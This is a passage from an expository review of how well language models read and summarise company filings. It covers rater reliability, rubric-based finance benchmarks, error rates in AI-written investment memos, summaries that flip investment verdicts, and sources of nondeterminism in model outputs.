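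The ratings are slightly more informative about the systems themselves. Three raters gave GPT-4 the highest average, one preferred Claude and one preferred Gemini, so it is doubtful which system was best overall. But all five rated Gemini the least concise and gave DeepSeek the lowest score for relevance, though one rater tied DeepSeek with Gemini on relevance. These last two results are probably the study's most solid findings.

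The automatic measures put other models first. Gemini was far ahead on ROUGE-1, with 0.56 against 0.31 for GPT-4 and 0.16 for DeepSeek. Length probably helped, since this version of ROUGE doesn't penalise extra words and a long answer has more chances to match the reference. But length can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini also led on Jaccard similarity, which does penalise extra words. Gemini came fourth on cosine similarity, with 0.63. One of Mohsin's tables puts Perplexity first on this measure, with 0.71, while another puts Claude first, with 0.68.

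Mohsin also reports that, in comparisons between the systems, GPT-4 won 59–66% of the time, depending on the company, and Gemini won 18–22%, even though their average ratings differ by only 0.07. The paper doesn't explain what counted as a win. It also doesn't identify who wrote the reference answers, so it's hard to know how well resemblance to them measures quality.

### What the pilot study can support

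Mohsin concludes that no system was best on every measure and that the differences between systems are tendencies under the test conditions. Both conclusions are fair, but the study's design leaves room for more doubt.

Because Mohsin shortened the business sections, the systems may have lacked essential material. If a company discusses its rivals in the part that was cut, even a capable system can't describe the company's competitive position well. Some of the questions also didn't fit the instructions, which demanded a concise, factual answer. One asked which business strategy the system thought suited the company best. Another, as printed, reads "Do your operational problems as not explicitly defined?", and it is hard to say what a good answer would be.

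The raters had backgrounds in engineering and language processing, although Mohsin sometimes calls them experts. They could probably judge well whether an answer was clear, but they would have been less likely than a credit analyst to notice that it had missed an important weakness in the business.

The study may also have used far fewer ratings than it reports. Mohsin reports 5,250 ratings, five for each answer, so each published average should cover 210 answers. An average of 210 whole-number scores can end in any two decimals, but an average of 21 can take only 21 different values between one whole number and the next. Of the 125 published averages, 122 are values that 21 scores could produce, which could hardly happen by chance. Most likely, each rater gave one score per filing, covering all ten answers. GPT-4's lead of 0.07 would then amount to one extra point on about one score in fourteen,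 from a sample of only 21 filings.

The study's conclusions about consistency have the weakest support. Mohsin asked each question once, so the results can't show whether a system would repeat its answer. Mohsin defines "prompt-level" variance as the variation in cosine similarity across the ten questions. This doesn't measure the effect of rewording, because the questions aren't paraphrases of each other. Some are also harder than others, so even a perfectly consistent system would show some variance. The table of variability instead reports how similar the five systems' answers were to each other for each filing, from 0.708 for Amazon's 2024 filing to 0.851 for Microsoft's 2023 filing.

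### Experts and rubrics

Better tests score an answer against a rubric, a list of the points a good answer should contain. A rubric for Harrow might include "states that two customers provide 40% of sales" and "weighs this risk against the company's low costs". Two analysts could then both get full marks even if one calls Harrow strong and the other calls it fragile.

Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *BIGFINANCEBENCH*, required each of these points to have a yes-or-no answer, give the exact value and period, cover a single idea, make sense without the rest of the rubric, and carry a weight from 1 to 10. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, a test of professional questions in finance and law, also used negative weights, so that an answer loses marks for mistakes that the experts anticipated.

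Even with rubrics, experts often disagree. In *FinResearchBench II* (Luan, Sun and colleagues, 2026), three financial analysts, each with about ten years' experience, made yes-or-no decisions on 4,052 items. Any two agreed 81% of the time on average, with a mean kappa of 0.622. The kappa between experts in *PRBench* was 0.589. In *ICBCBench* (2026), more than 30 finance professionals graded reports, and the correlation between experts' grades was 0.638. Agreement seems to be higher when the work is mostly numerical. In *FrontierFinance*, graders assessed work such as financial models. The correlation between their grades was 0.986, and they rarely disagreed about whether a number was correct.

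All of these values are far above Mohsin's, but expertise and better marking schemes explain only part of the difference. Luan and colleagues pooled reports from ten products of very different quality, which made it easier for their analysts to agree. Mohsin calculated agreement within one system at a time, where most answers got similar scores. Having financial experts and engineers score the same answers, with and without a rubric, would separate these effects, but nobody seems to have done this.

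Model judges that use rubrics agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. Luan and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.694 between models and people, and *PRBench* reported about 0.60 for its two best judges. This is a good reason to use model judges to mark thousands of answers, but it doesn't show that they are right where experts disagree. Some comparisons also favour the model because they measure its agreement with an average of experts, which is easier to match than a single expert because averaging smooths out individual quirks. In *FinTrace* (2026), the judge's agreement with the average of two experts on the quality of final answers was 0.720, while the experts' agreement with each other was 0.567.

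Removing rubric items that call for judgment can also make a test more reliable. Luan and colleagues started with 14,450 candidate items and kept only those on which three model judges agreed for all ten reports. They then dropped items that every report passed or every report failed, which left 2,600. Items about insight were the least stable. When the same model marked the same report three times, its marks changed at least once on 10.0% of these items, compared with 6.9% of items about following instructions.

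Wang and colleagues excluded opinion questions so that any expert with a legitimate method would reach the same figure. Vals AI's single-answer rule has a similar effect, and may help explain why the best score on the qualitative questions in version 2 of its Finance Agent test was as high as 83.4%. One of those questions involves comparing how Walmart, Costco and Target prioritise spending on investment, dividends, share repurchases and debt. That requires some interpretation, but most of the answer is in the filings.

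### Scores on rubric-based tests

Two other tests come closer to an analyst's full report. *FinDeepResearch* (Zhu, Ng and colleagues, 2025) asked 16 systems for structured reports on 64 companies in eight markets, with 247 items to mark in each report. For factual items, a model checked the answer against a reference. For summaries, the model picked out three to five main claims in the reference and counted how many the answer covered. For the most open-ended items, it wrote a ten-point marking scheme from the reference and used it to score the answer.

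*FinanceHarness* (Xiao, Han and colleagues, 2026) introduced FinanceGym, a set of 400 research questions with 2,464 expert-checked items. The questions came from a large collection of web articles, so they cover much more than filings. A model judge scores each item from 0 (not addressed) to 4 (fully supported by evidence), and the overall score is the average share of available points.

| Test | Material | Best score |
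|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Reports on 64 companies | 37.9% |
| Akyürek and colleagues | 300 hard finance questions | 39% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 400 research questions | 44.9% |
| Luan and colleagues | 104 questions from users of a research service | 58.6% |
| Wang and colleagues | 928 questions from finance professionals | 58.8% |

These figures come from questions selected because models did badly on them, so they don't show the share of interpretations that a model gets right overall. Wang and colleagues, who work mainly at Rogo, accepted a question only if Rogo's own financial-research agent and at least one other leading system had failed to answer it. Akyürek and colleagues chose as their hard questions the ones that models did worst on. The best score on all 600 finance questions was 51%.

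The FinanceGym score combines two kinds of item that test different abilities. Some cover facts available before a cut-off date, and others cover what happened afterwards. Claude Opus 4.7, with a simple search tool, scored 50.1% on the first kind and 9.9% on the second. The first figure is more relevant to reading filings, because an analyst can interpret a disclosure sensibly and still fail to predict the next year's events.

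Zhu and colleagues' results are the most direct evidence that interpretation is harder for models than finding facts. The best scores were 59.5% for recognising facts, about 45% for calculating and summarising, and 20.3% for interpretation. The systems date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better. The marking may also have been harsh, because each company has one approved interpretation, in a reference report that models drafted and financial experts corrected. A sound answer with a different emphasis could therefore lose points. The reference answers in Mohsin's study had the same problem.

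A rubric also covers only the points its writers expected. An answer about Harrow could earn full marks for mentioning both customers and weighing them against the low costs, yet still contain an invented market-share figure that no rubric item covers. In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) looked for such errors by splitting whole memos into individual claims and checking each one against the company's documents.

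## Errors in summaries and investment memos

An investment memo is a short report on a company's results and prospects. The memos in Luo and colleagues' test contained about fifty claims each. Someone who relies on such a memo wants to know whether any of its claims is wrong. Luo and colleagues measured both the share of claims that were wrong and the share of memos with at least one wrong claim, and the second was much higher.

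### Checking memos claim by claim

The study covered 30 large US companies, three from each of ten sectors, over the 12 quarters from 2023 through 2025. For each of the 360 combinations of company and quarter, it used a bundle of official documents: the 10-Q or 10-K, the earnings release (the press announcement of the results) and, where available, slides and the transcript of management's call with investors.

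Four systems each wrote one memo per bundle, 1,440 in total. Codex, running on GPT-5.5, and Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, worked as agents. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-flash received the whole bundle in one prompt. The systems were told to write 900–1,200 words, include a table of key figures, and avoid price targets and outside knowledge. They were also told to state that a figure was not disclosed if the bundle lacked it.

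Software then split the memos into 77,272 claims. A second program searched the same bundle for evidence on each one. Before using a piece of evidence, it checked that the company, period, definition, accounting basis, scope and units all matched the claim, so that a full-year figure could not count for or against a quarterly one. Each claim got one of five labels:

| Label | Meaning | Share of claims, by system |
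|---|---|---|
| Verified | Matching evidence supports the claim | 37–47% |
| Partially verified | The main point has support, but some detail does not | 27–42% |
| Not applicable | An opinion or disclaimer, with no fact to check | 8–19% |
| Unverified | A factual claim that the evidence can't settle | 5–11% |
| Refuted | Matching evidence directly contradicts the claim | 1.17–1.77% |

Only refuted claims count as errors, so a refutation rate of 1.2% doesn't imply that the other 98.8% of claims are right. The program fully confirmed fewer than half of each system's claims.

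### Few refuted claims, many contaminated memos

Luo and colleagues call a memo contaminated if it contains at least one refuted claim. The share of contaminated memos ranged from 36.94% to 41.11% across systems.

Much of the gap between the two rates arises because each memo contains many claims. If each claim has a probability p of being refuted and errors are independent, a memo with n claims has a 1 − (1 − p)^n chance of containing at least one refuted claim. Codex had a refutation rate of 1.77% and averaged 63.2 claims per memo, so the formula predicts that 68% of its memos would contain at least one. The actual figure was 36.94%.

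| | Codex | Claude | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims per memo | 63.2 | 49.8 | 48.4 | 53.3 |
| Refuted claims | 1.77% | 1.28% | 1.17% | 1.19% |
| Contaminated memos if errors were independent | 68% | 47% | 43% | 47% |
| Contaminated memos observed | 36.94% | 40.56% | 40.28% | 41.11% |
| Refuted claims per contaminated memo | 3.02 | 1.57 | 1.41 | 1.54 |

Errors therefore cluster in some memos, while others have none. This clustering is strong for Codex and fairly weak for the other three, where the formula's estimate is within about three to seven points of the observed rate.

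Codex wrote 25 memos with six or more refuted claims, while no other system wrote more than one. Of Codex's 402 refuted claims, 132 wrongly stated that a figure was not disclosed. Qwen made this mistake twice, and Claude and DeepSeek never did. A memo tends to repeat its main figures in the text, the table and the conclusion, so one missed figure can produce several refuted claims, which likely explains Codex's clusters. Without the 132 claims, Codex's refutation rate would be 1.19%, the same as Qwen's.

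Codex had the lowest contamination rate, but with 360 memos per system, a gap of about four points could easily be chance. More expensive models do not seem to have been much less prone to contamination. The researchers estimated that a memo cost about $1.50 with GPT-5.5 and 4 cents with Qwen.

The formula also gives a rough idea of how much better models would have to become. At a refutation rate of 1.2%, a note with ten claims would have an 11% chance of contamination, and a report with a hundred claims would have a 70% chance. To bring a fifty-claim memo down to 5%, the refutation rate would have to fall to about one claim in a thousand. (Clustering would make the target somewhat easier to reach.)

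Contamination measures how often a memo needs checking, not how harmful its errors are, since a trivial slip counts as much as a wrong profit figure. Readers can't limit the check to certain claims, because a refuted claim looks like any other.

### Time, unit, context and concept

Most refuted claims were wrong numbers. Incorrect values made up between 61% and 88% of each system's refutations, and incorrect growth calculations between 6% and 25%. To find out how such errors arise, Luo and colleagues asked an investment practitioner to read individual memos from Codex, Claude and DeepSeek against the source documents. The practitioner's examples fell into four overlapping patterns:

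| Pattern | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The memo includes something from outside the reporting period | Presenting a later event as an established fact |
| Unit | The figure exists in the source, but its size or direction is wrong | Turning a fall into a rise |
| Context | The model uses the right document but the wrong place in it | Swapping two neighbouring rows of a table of forecasts |
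| Concept | The model treats two different measures as one | Using operating cash flow for free cash flow |

The name "unit" is slightly misleading because the pattern covers any wrong sign or magnitude. Concept errors, such as confusing operating cash flow with free cash flow, can be large. Home Depot's operating cash flow for fiscal 2024 was $19.8 billion, but its free cash flow, which subtracts spending on stores and equipment, was about $16.3 billion.

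Time errors are the hardest to detect with these labels. If a memo on the first quarter of 2024 mentions a deal from that summer, no sentence in the bundle contradicts it, so the claim will probably be labelled unverified and not counted as an error, even if the memo's whole outlook depends on it. The models may well have learned about such events in training, since all the quarters were over when they wrote the memos. In real use, a model writing about the latest quarter would know less about what happened afterwards.

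A memo can also contradict itself, and checking each claim against the source may not reveal this. *Deep FinResearch Bench* describes an AI-written report that assumed annual revenue growth of 8%, although the revenue table in another section implied about 9.9%. In another report, the valuation used operating margins of 32–34%, while the forecast had them rising above 35%. The researchers found almost no such contradictions in reports by professional analysts. They suspect that the AI agents research each section separately and never reconcile the results.

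### How reliable the labels are

The contamination rates depend on how accurately claims are labelled as refuted, so Luo and colleagues had people review 200 refuted claims, 50 from each system. The reviewers confirmed 188 of them, or 94%. At the sample's 6% error rate, about 64 of all 1,063 refuted claims would be false alarms. Even if each false alarm were the only refuted claim in its memo, about 35% of all memos would still be contaminated.

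The number of errors that the program missed is a bigger uncertainty. The researchers also sampled 500 verified claims, singled out 22 that looked suspicious and reviewed a random 120 of the rest. But the preprint has placeholders where the results should be, so it doesn't estimate how many wrong claims passed as verified.

The paper prints a complete Codex memo on Home Depot's fourth quarter of fiscal 2024, which illustrates both problems. It labels all 47 of the memo's claims, seven of them as refuted. Readers can check many of the labels against the company's earnings release (The Home Depot, 2025).

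Three of the refutations appear to concern the same false statement, that growth in comparable sales was not disclosed. (Comparable sales leave out the effect of changes such as newly opened stores.) The release gives the growth as 0.8%, so the memo should count as contaminated. But two other refutations concern sales per square foot of $556.90, which is the figure in the release. The program may have compared it with the full-year figure of $599.92. Luo and colleagues report seeing this kind of mix-up when they traced some labels by hand.

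The program also let real errors through. It verified operating cash flow of $19.8 billion for the "current" period, which was a quarter, but the figure covers the whole year. In its section on the latest quarter, the memo gives sales of building materials as $52.8 billion, which is impossible because the company's total sales for the quarter were $39.7 billion. The program rated that claim "partially verified". It gave the same rating to the statement that no listed driver had declined, which directly follows a sentence about a 0.3% fall in sales of decor.

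A single memo isn't enough to estimate an error rate, and the audit suggests that most of the "refuted" labels are correct. But the example makes it hard to assume that claims labelled "verified" or "partially verified" are accurate.

Error rates are much higher when each claim must be supported by the source cited for it. In *Deep FinResearch Bench*, four commercial research agents wrote reports on large US companies, and models checked each claim against the web page it cited. In reports that followed one research firm's format, the cited pages supported between 53% and 86% of the claims, depending on the agent. Between 11% and 34% of claims were not in the cited source at all, and the rest had links that were too general or inaccessible to check. These rates are not directly comparable with those for the memos, because the agents ran on 2025 models and searched the open web. The standards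 also differ, since a true claim with the wrong citation counts as an error here, while a claim counts as refuted only if there is evidence that it is false.

### Correcting the draft automatically

Software that can find wrong claims in a finished memo could also send them back to the model for correction. Luo and colleagues sketch a system that would do this and pass unresolved memos to a person, but they haven't tested it. Anthropic's published example agents for financial work rely on human sign-off.

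*FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) tested a similar idea on answers to financial questions. The system splits an answer into claims and compares each with passages and table cells. If a claim is a calculated figure, such as a margin, the system finds the formula and recalculates the figure. It then rewrites any claim that the evidence contradicts or fails to support. On three sets of questions, 15–22% of claims from GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning were contradicted or unsupported, compared with 3.6–4.9% of claims from the full system.

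In a sample of 300 rewritten claims, rewriting introduced a new mistake in 4.1%, and the risk grows with the number of claims that need rewriting. The system's detection rate fell to 71.4% when a wrong figure was within 5% of the right one. An analyst might overlook the same errors, because a revenue figure that is 3% off looks normal.

About half of the system's false alarms came from hedged wording such as "approximately". A system that rewrites a sound claim because it is hedged may remove a qualification that the reader needs. Guo and colleagues used older models and short answers, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a memo with fifty claims.

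### When a summary changes the verdict

A memo can mislead even when all its numbers are right. In the Home Depot memo, Codex wrote that quarterly sales had risen by 14.1% and earnings per share by 7.1%, to $3.02. The program verified both claims, and both match the release. But the quarter had 14 weeks, up from 13 a year earlier. According to The Home Depot, the extra week added about $2.5 billion in sales, roughly half of the increase, and about $0.30 in earnings per share. Without it, earnings per share would have been about $2.72, less than the previous year's $2.82. The memo never mentions the extra week, so its readers would think earnings per share had grown when they had arguably fallen.

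Some checks look for lost qualifications. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), a paper on detecting unsupported statements, uses a list of ten types of error in financial summaries, including omitted qualifiers and over-generalisation. But the model that applies the list has to identify the faulty statement in the summary, which works better for a claim that has lost its "approximately" than for a caveat left out entirely.

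Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, tested the consequence directly by asking whether a summary leads to a different investment verdict from the full text. Their procedure has three steps:

1. A "decision model" reads the full text and gives probabilities that the share's return over the next quarter will be below −5% (bearish), between −5% and 5% (neutral) or above 5% (bullish). It does this three times. The researchers average the probabilities and take the most likely outcome as the verdict.
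2. Another model summarises the text in exactly 20 bullet points, about 4% of the original length.
3. The decision model reads the summary three times in the same way. If the verdict has changed, that is a decision flip.

They also measured smaller changes with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the three probabilities. Suppose the full MD&A of Harrow Pumps gives 20% bearish, 35% neutral and 45% bullish, and a summary gives 25%, 45% and 30%. The verdict flips from bullish to neutral, and the distance is (5 + 10 + 15) / 2 = 15 percentage points. The average distance for plain summaries of MD&A sections was also 15 points. A fairly modest change can therefore flip a verdict that was close to begin with.

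The test covered companies in the S&P 100, an index of very large US companies, over the first three quarters of fiscal 2025. It used 300 MD&A sections from 10-Qs and 297 transcripts of earnings calls. Plain summaries by GPT-5.4-mini flipped 31.5% of the verdicts on MD&A sections and 24.9% of those on calls. Some of these flips occurred because a model doesn't always give the same verdict twice, but when the decision models reread the full text, only 7.0% of verdicts on MD&A sections and 5.7% of those on calls changed.

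Lee and colleagues tried four summarising models, and each flipped more than twice as many verdicts as rereading did. On the same document, some models' summaries made the verdict more bullish and others made it more bearish. Any two models led to the same verdict only about 75% of the time, so an investor who switches summarising tools may change some verdicts without noticing.

In a smaller test with 150 documents, the researchers varied the length of the summaries from 5 to 40 bullet points. The probabilities moved closer to those for the full text as the summaries got longer, but flips remained well above the rereading rate.

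### Lost caveats

To see what the summaries left out, Lee and colleagues had a model split each document into single facts and sort them into three groups. Headline facts carry the main signal, and context facts affect how to read it, for example by giving a cause, a comparison or a caveat. Everything else is boilerplate. In Home Depot's case, the 14.1% rise in sales would be a headline fact and the extra week would be context. Context made up 25% of the facts in the MD&A sections but only 9% of those in the plain summaries.

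They then added some of the missing facts to the summaries that had flipped a verdict. Restoring context brought back the original verdict for 37% of the flipped MD&A sections, compared with 16–19% when they added the same number of boilerplate or randomly chosen facts. The extra text alone therefore explains part of the recovery, but context had a clearly larger effect.

The comparison with boilerplate is weaker than it looks because the definitions partly determine the result. The labelling model sorted facts by whether removing them would change how the decision model read a headline, so context was bound to affect verdicts more than boilerplate. The randomly chosen facts are a fairer comparison, and they also did worse than context.

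But missing context can't explain all the flips, because 63% of the flipped MD&A verdicts stayed flipped even after the researchers restored it. Summaries of earnings calls kept most of their context because the transcripts are shorter, yet they still flipped a quarter of the verdicts. For calls, restoring context recovered 33% of the flips, compared with 19–27% for the other facts. Some flips may come from the choice of headlines, and others from factual errors, which the flip rate doesn't separate from omissions.

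The instructions may also have encouraged the model to drop caveats, because they allowed exactly one fact per bullet point. "Sales rose 14.1%" and "the quarter had an extra week" would therefore take up two of the 20 bullet points, and a model choosing the most important facts might well drop the second. Many people ask for summaries without such a rule, and those summaries might keep more caveats.

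### Keeping the caveats and checking the source

The simplest remedy is a better prompt. Lee and colleagues told the summarising model to keep the comparison that gives a number its meaning, along with any caveat that would materially change the interpretation. The limit of 20 bullet points stayed the same. They also tried two methods that use a second summarising model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash:

| What the decision models read | Flips, MD&A | Flips, earnings calls |
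|---|---|---|
| The full text again | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| Plain summary | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| Two models' summaries merged into one | 25.6% | 21.7% |
| Summary with the qualifier-keeping prompt | 21.2% | 22.1% |
| Better of two such summaries, checked against the source | 19.5% | 19.9% |

The new prompt removed about a third of the flips for MD&A sections. For earnings calls, the improvement was small enough that it could be due to chance. Besides asking for qualifiers, the prompt told the summariser that another model would make a bearish, neutral or bullish judgment from the bullet points, and asked it to preserve the direction and confidence of the source. Some of the gain may come from telling the model what the test was, so a user who only adds "keep the caveats" to a prompt might see less benefit.

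In the last method, two models each write a summary with the new prompt. An agent looks for points where the summaries disagree, searches the original document for the relevant terms and reads short passages around them. It must make at least four such checks. It then picks the summary that overstates the source less or, if they overstate it equally, the one that covers more of the important material.

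On a Lockheed Martin earnings call, for example, management described Golden Dome, a planned US missile defence system, as an opportunity that it could not yet quantify, and warned that older programmes might still cause losses. One summary called munitions and Golden Dome the main new upside and left out the warning. The agent chose the other summary, which kept both qualifications. The full text and the chosen summary each led to a neutral verdict, while the rejected summary led to a bullish one.

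The agent may only choose between the summaries. In early trials, Lee and colleagues let it edit them, but the edits tended to break up the context that the summaries had preserved. This fits with the new mistakes that Guo and colleagues found in rewritten claims.

Most of the benefit seems to come from the new prompt, since adding the source check brought no clear improvement over the prompt alone. With one of the decision models, the share of verdicts that flipped was 2.0 percentage points lower on MD&A sections and 3.7 points lower on calls when the agent chose between the two summaries than when the choice was random. Only the difference on calls was statistically significant. The check is cheap, though, as the whole procedure cost about 3 cents per MD&A section, compared with 2.2 cents for a plain summary. Even with the check, about one verdict in five flipped.

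### What a flipped verdict means

Both decision models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, are small and inexpensive. Larger models might be less swayed by a summary, or they might notice caveats in the full text that the small ones ignore, in which case a summary that omits those caveats would do more harm. Lee and colleagues did not test human analysts, who could notice that a summary seems one-sided and open the filing.

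The flip rate uses the verdict on the full text as a reference point, but it doesn't show which of the two verdicts was closer to the share's later return. A model may give too little weight to a serious risk in a long document, as Liu and Liu found. A short summary that makes such a risk more prominent could flip the verdict for a good reason, and the test would still count the flip as a failure.

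A trial in a commercial share-forecasting product suggests that this may happen. Lee and colleagues measured the correlation between the product's ranking of expected returns and the ranking of actual returns in the next quarter. It was 8.3% higher with source-checked summaries than with the full disclosures, and 23.8% higher than with plain summaries. These figures imply that plain summaries made the forecasts worse, with a correlation about an eighth lower than with the full disclosures. They report only relative changes, and the trial covered three quarters of disclosures from S&P 100 companies, so the advantage of source-checked summaries over the full disclosures could be luck.

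## Repeating the same question

When the decision models in Lee and colleagues' test were given the same text a second time, some of their verdicts changed, even though the document, the question and the settings were the same. Language models often give different answers to a repeated question, partly because of how they select words and partly because of the computers that run them.

### Why identical inputs give different outputs

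The most familiar cause is the random draw that picks each token. In the earlier example of three candidate tokens with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, two runs pick the same token only 46% of the time at a temperature of 1, and 65% of the time at a temperature of 0.5. Most tokens in a real answer are much more predictable, but there are many of them. If two runs have a 99% chance of matching at each step, they have only about a 5% chance of producing the same 300-token answer. Once the runs differ at one token, the model continues from two different texts, so a small difference can grow.

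A user can remove the random draw by setting the temperature to zero, but some newer models don't allow this. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) found that GPT-5-mini didn't accept a custom temperature and that GPT-5.2 accepted one only with its built-in reasoning switched off.

Even at a temperature of zero, rounding can change the result. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can affect the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,230 + 4, it rounds 1,234 down to 1,230, then does the same after adding the second 4. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,238 and rounds up to 1,240. A model does a huge number of such sums for every token. When two candidate tokens have almost the same score, a rounding difference can determine which one the model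 picks.

In September 2025, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, traced most of the variation to the number of requests a server handles at once. Servers process requests from many users together, in batches, and the size of the batch affects how the software splits up each sum. A question can therefore get slightly different arithmetic when the server is busy, though the text of the other users' requests doesn't affect the answer. Many engineers had thought that the order varied because parallel processors finish their work at unpredictable times.

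Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All of the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight gave as "New York City", both of which are true.

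*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and type of processors can also change a model's output. The effect was strongest in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. A rounding difference early in those steps can change the reasoning that follows and sometimes the answer.

With retrieval, the model's input may vary between runs. If two passages have the same relevance score, the search software may list them in a different order, which changes the text the model receives. Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, prevented this by breaking ties with fixed rules, such as ordering passages by their section of the 10-K. That doesn't help with agents, which write their own searches and may write different ones on each run.

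The model can also change without notice, because providers often sell a model under a general name and can replace the version behind it. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, measured how often agents claimed to have found a pattern in random data. The study had to use two OpenAI models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, under undated names. When testing a new instruction, Liu reran the old one alongside it in case the models had changed. With the old instruction, the rate of false claims had moved from 16% to 20% for Sol and from 44% to 41% for Terra, differences small enough to be chance. An analyst could run a similar check by occasionally repeating a few questions with known answers.

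### What serving software can fix

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the key calculations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With this version, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a test with a smaller model, the new version took 42 seconds to handle 1,000 requests, up from 26.

Two programs for running open-weight models now offer the same kind of fix. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for one, SGLang. In 50 trials with Qwen3-8B, a small model, normal mode produced as many as 18 different outputs for a single prompt, while deterministic mode gave the same output every time. Deterministic mode slowed the model by about 34% on average. Users can also fix the seed, the number that starts the random draws, so that answers repeat even at temperatures above zero.

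The other program, vLLM, has a similar switch. Its documentation page, *Batch Invariance*, describes the feature as in beta and lists the processors and models that work with it.

Only the operator of the server can turn these options on. A bank that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can turn them on, but a customer of a hosted model depends on the provider. Results may also change with a new processor or software version, so a firm that wants to reproduce an answer years later would have to preserve the whole setup.

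### Measuring how much answers differ

Researchers use several measures of consistency, and the choice of measure can reverse the result. The **exact-match rate** is the share of runs whose output matches a reference output character for character. The reference may be the first run or the most common answer. **Edit distance** is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one text into another. Khatchadourian and Franco divide it by the length of the longer text, so 0 means identical and 1 means completely different.

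They also count two answers as having a **factual difference** if the answers cite different sources or if any figure differs by more than 5%, ignoring formatting such as commas.

Suppose the first answer about Harrow Pumps is "Total long-term debt was $450.0 million." Two later runs cite the same page and give these answers:

| Later answer | Exact match | Edit distance | Factual difference |
|---|---|---|---|
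| Long-term debt totalled $450.0 million. | No | 0.35 | No |
| Total long-term debt was $412.6 million. | No | 0.075 | Yes |

The reworded answer fails the exact match, but it does not differ factually from the original because the figure and the source are the same. Edit distance wrongly rates the false answer as much closer to the original than the reworded one, because the false answer changes only three characters.

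For filings, the factual measure is the most useful of the three, but its 5% tolerance is generous. It would treat $430 million and $450 million as the same answer. It could also miss a change from "rose by 3%" to "fell by 3%", because the number stays the same.

When the answers are labels, researchers often use **Fleiss' kappa**. Suppose three runs sort ten sentences by whether they are about the future. All three runs agree on eight sentences, with five "yes" and three "no". They split two to one on the other two sentences, once in favour of each label. The calculation goes as follows:

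1. For each sentence, find the share of pairs of runs that agree. It is 1 when all three runs agree and 1/3 when they split two to one.
2. Average these shares to get the observed agreement: (8 + 2 × 1/3) / 10 = 86.7%.
3. Square each label's overall share and add the squares to get the agreement expected by chance. Of the 30 labels, 18 are "yes" and 12 are "no", so the result is 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%.
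4. Apply the chance correction: (0.867 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.72.

Some studies report how often all runs agree, a figure that depends heavily on the number of runs. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, gives the example of a model that returns one label 90% of the time and another 10%. Three runs of this model will all agree 73% of the time, but eight runs will all agree only 43% of the time.

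### Fifty runs of three older models

The largest study of repetition in finance is *Assessing Consistency and Reproducibility in the Outputs of Large Language Models* (Wang and Wang, 2025). Wang and Wang ran five kinds of task 50 times each over 50 days, from late December 2024 to mid-February 2025, and collected more than 3.4 million outputs. They kept the temperature at zero and used a different seed for each run. They tested three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, which are now several generations old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

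| Task | Measure | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify forward-looking sentences in the MD&A | Kappa | 0.93 | 0.97 | – |
| Label text as positive, neutral or negative | Kappa | above 0.94 | above 0.94 | – |
| Sort central bank statements into five classes | Kappa | 0.91 | 0.86 | – |
| Summarise an MD&A | Average difference in length | – | 8.5% | – |
| Answer questions from an earnings call | Average difference in length | 14.9% | 8.2% | – |
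| Predict a company's future earnings | Average difference in amount | 9.9% | 6.2% | 2.1% |

Consistency was almost perfect for simple labels and weaker for more complex tasks. GPT-4o-mini gave the same answer in all 50 runs for 96% of the sentences in the first task, but for only 56% of the central bank sentences, which it rated on a five-step scale from "dovish" to "hawkish". The newer model was less consistent than the older one on that task.

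The summaries seemed very stable by one measure, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98 between any two summaries of the same MD&A. Wang and Wang also used FinBERT, a small model trained on financial text, to classify each summary's tone as positive, neutral or negative. Two summaries of the same MD&A got different labels about 16% of the time. These differences in tone could matter to an investor despite the high similarity score.

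The study also leaves out the tasks that matter most to someone reading a 10-K. None of the five involved finding a figure in a complete filing, and the labelling tasks used single sentences or paragraphs. Long documents and multi-step questions give a model's answers more opportunities to vary. *One Run Is Not Enough* (Ni, Evkaya and de Carvalho, 2026) found a similar pattern when GPT-4o was asked data science questions 100 times each. Some of the harder questions produced correct and failed answers about equally often.

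Wang and Wang also compared the models' consistency with that of experts who had labelled more than 4,000 sentences from financial news. GPT-4o-mini was more consistent than the experts on 52.5% of the sentences, less consistent on 4.8%, and equally consistent on the rest. It remained consistent even on sentences that had split the experts evenly.

That comparison favours the models because the experts' score measures how often different people agree with each other, while the model's score measures how often one model agrees with itself. A fairer test would have each expert label the same sentences again several weeks later. Consistency is also not always desirable when a sentence is ambiguous. If half the experts label a sentence "positive" and half label it "neutral", a model that labels it "positive" 50 times out of 50 hides the ambiguity from the user.

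### Are larger models less consistent?

Khatchadourian and Franco reached a more surprising conclusion in November 2025. They tested five models on three tasks: answering questions about the 10-Ks of Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan, writing database queries, and writing short client messages in a fixed format. Each model did each task 16 times at each of two temperatures. These were the exact-match rates at a temperature of zero:

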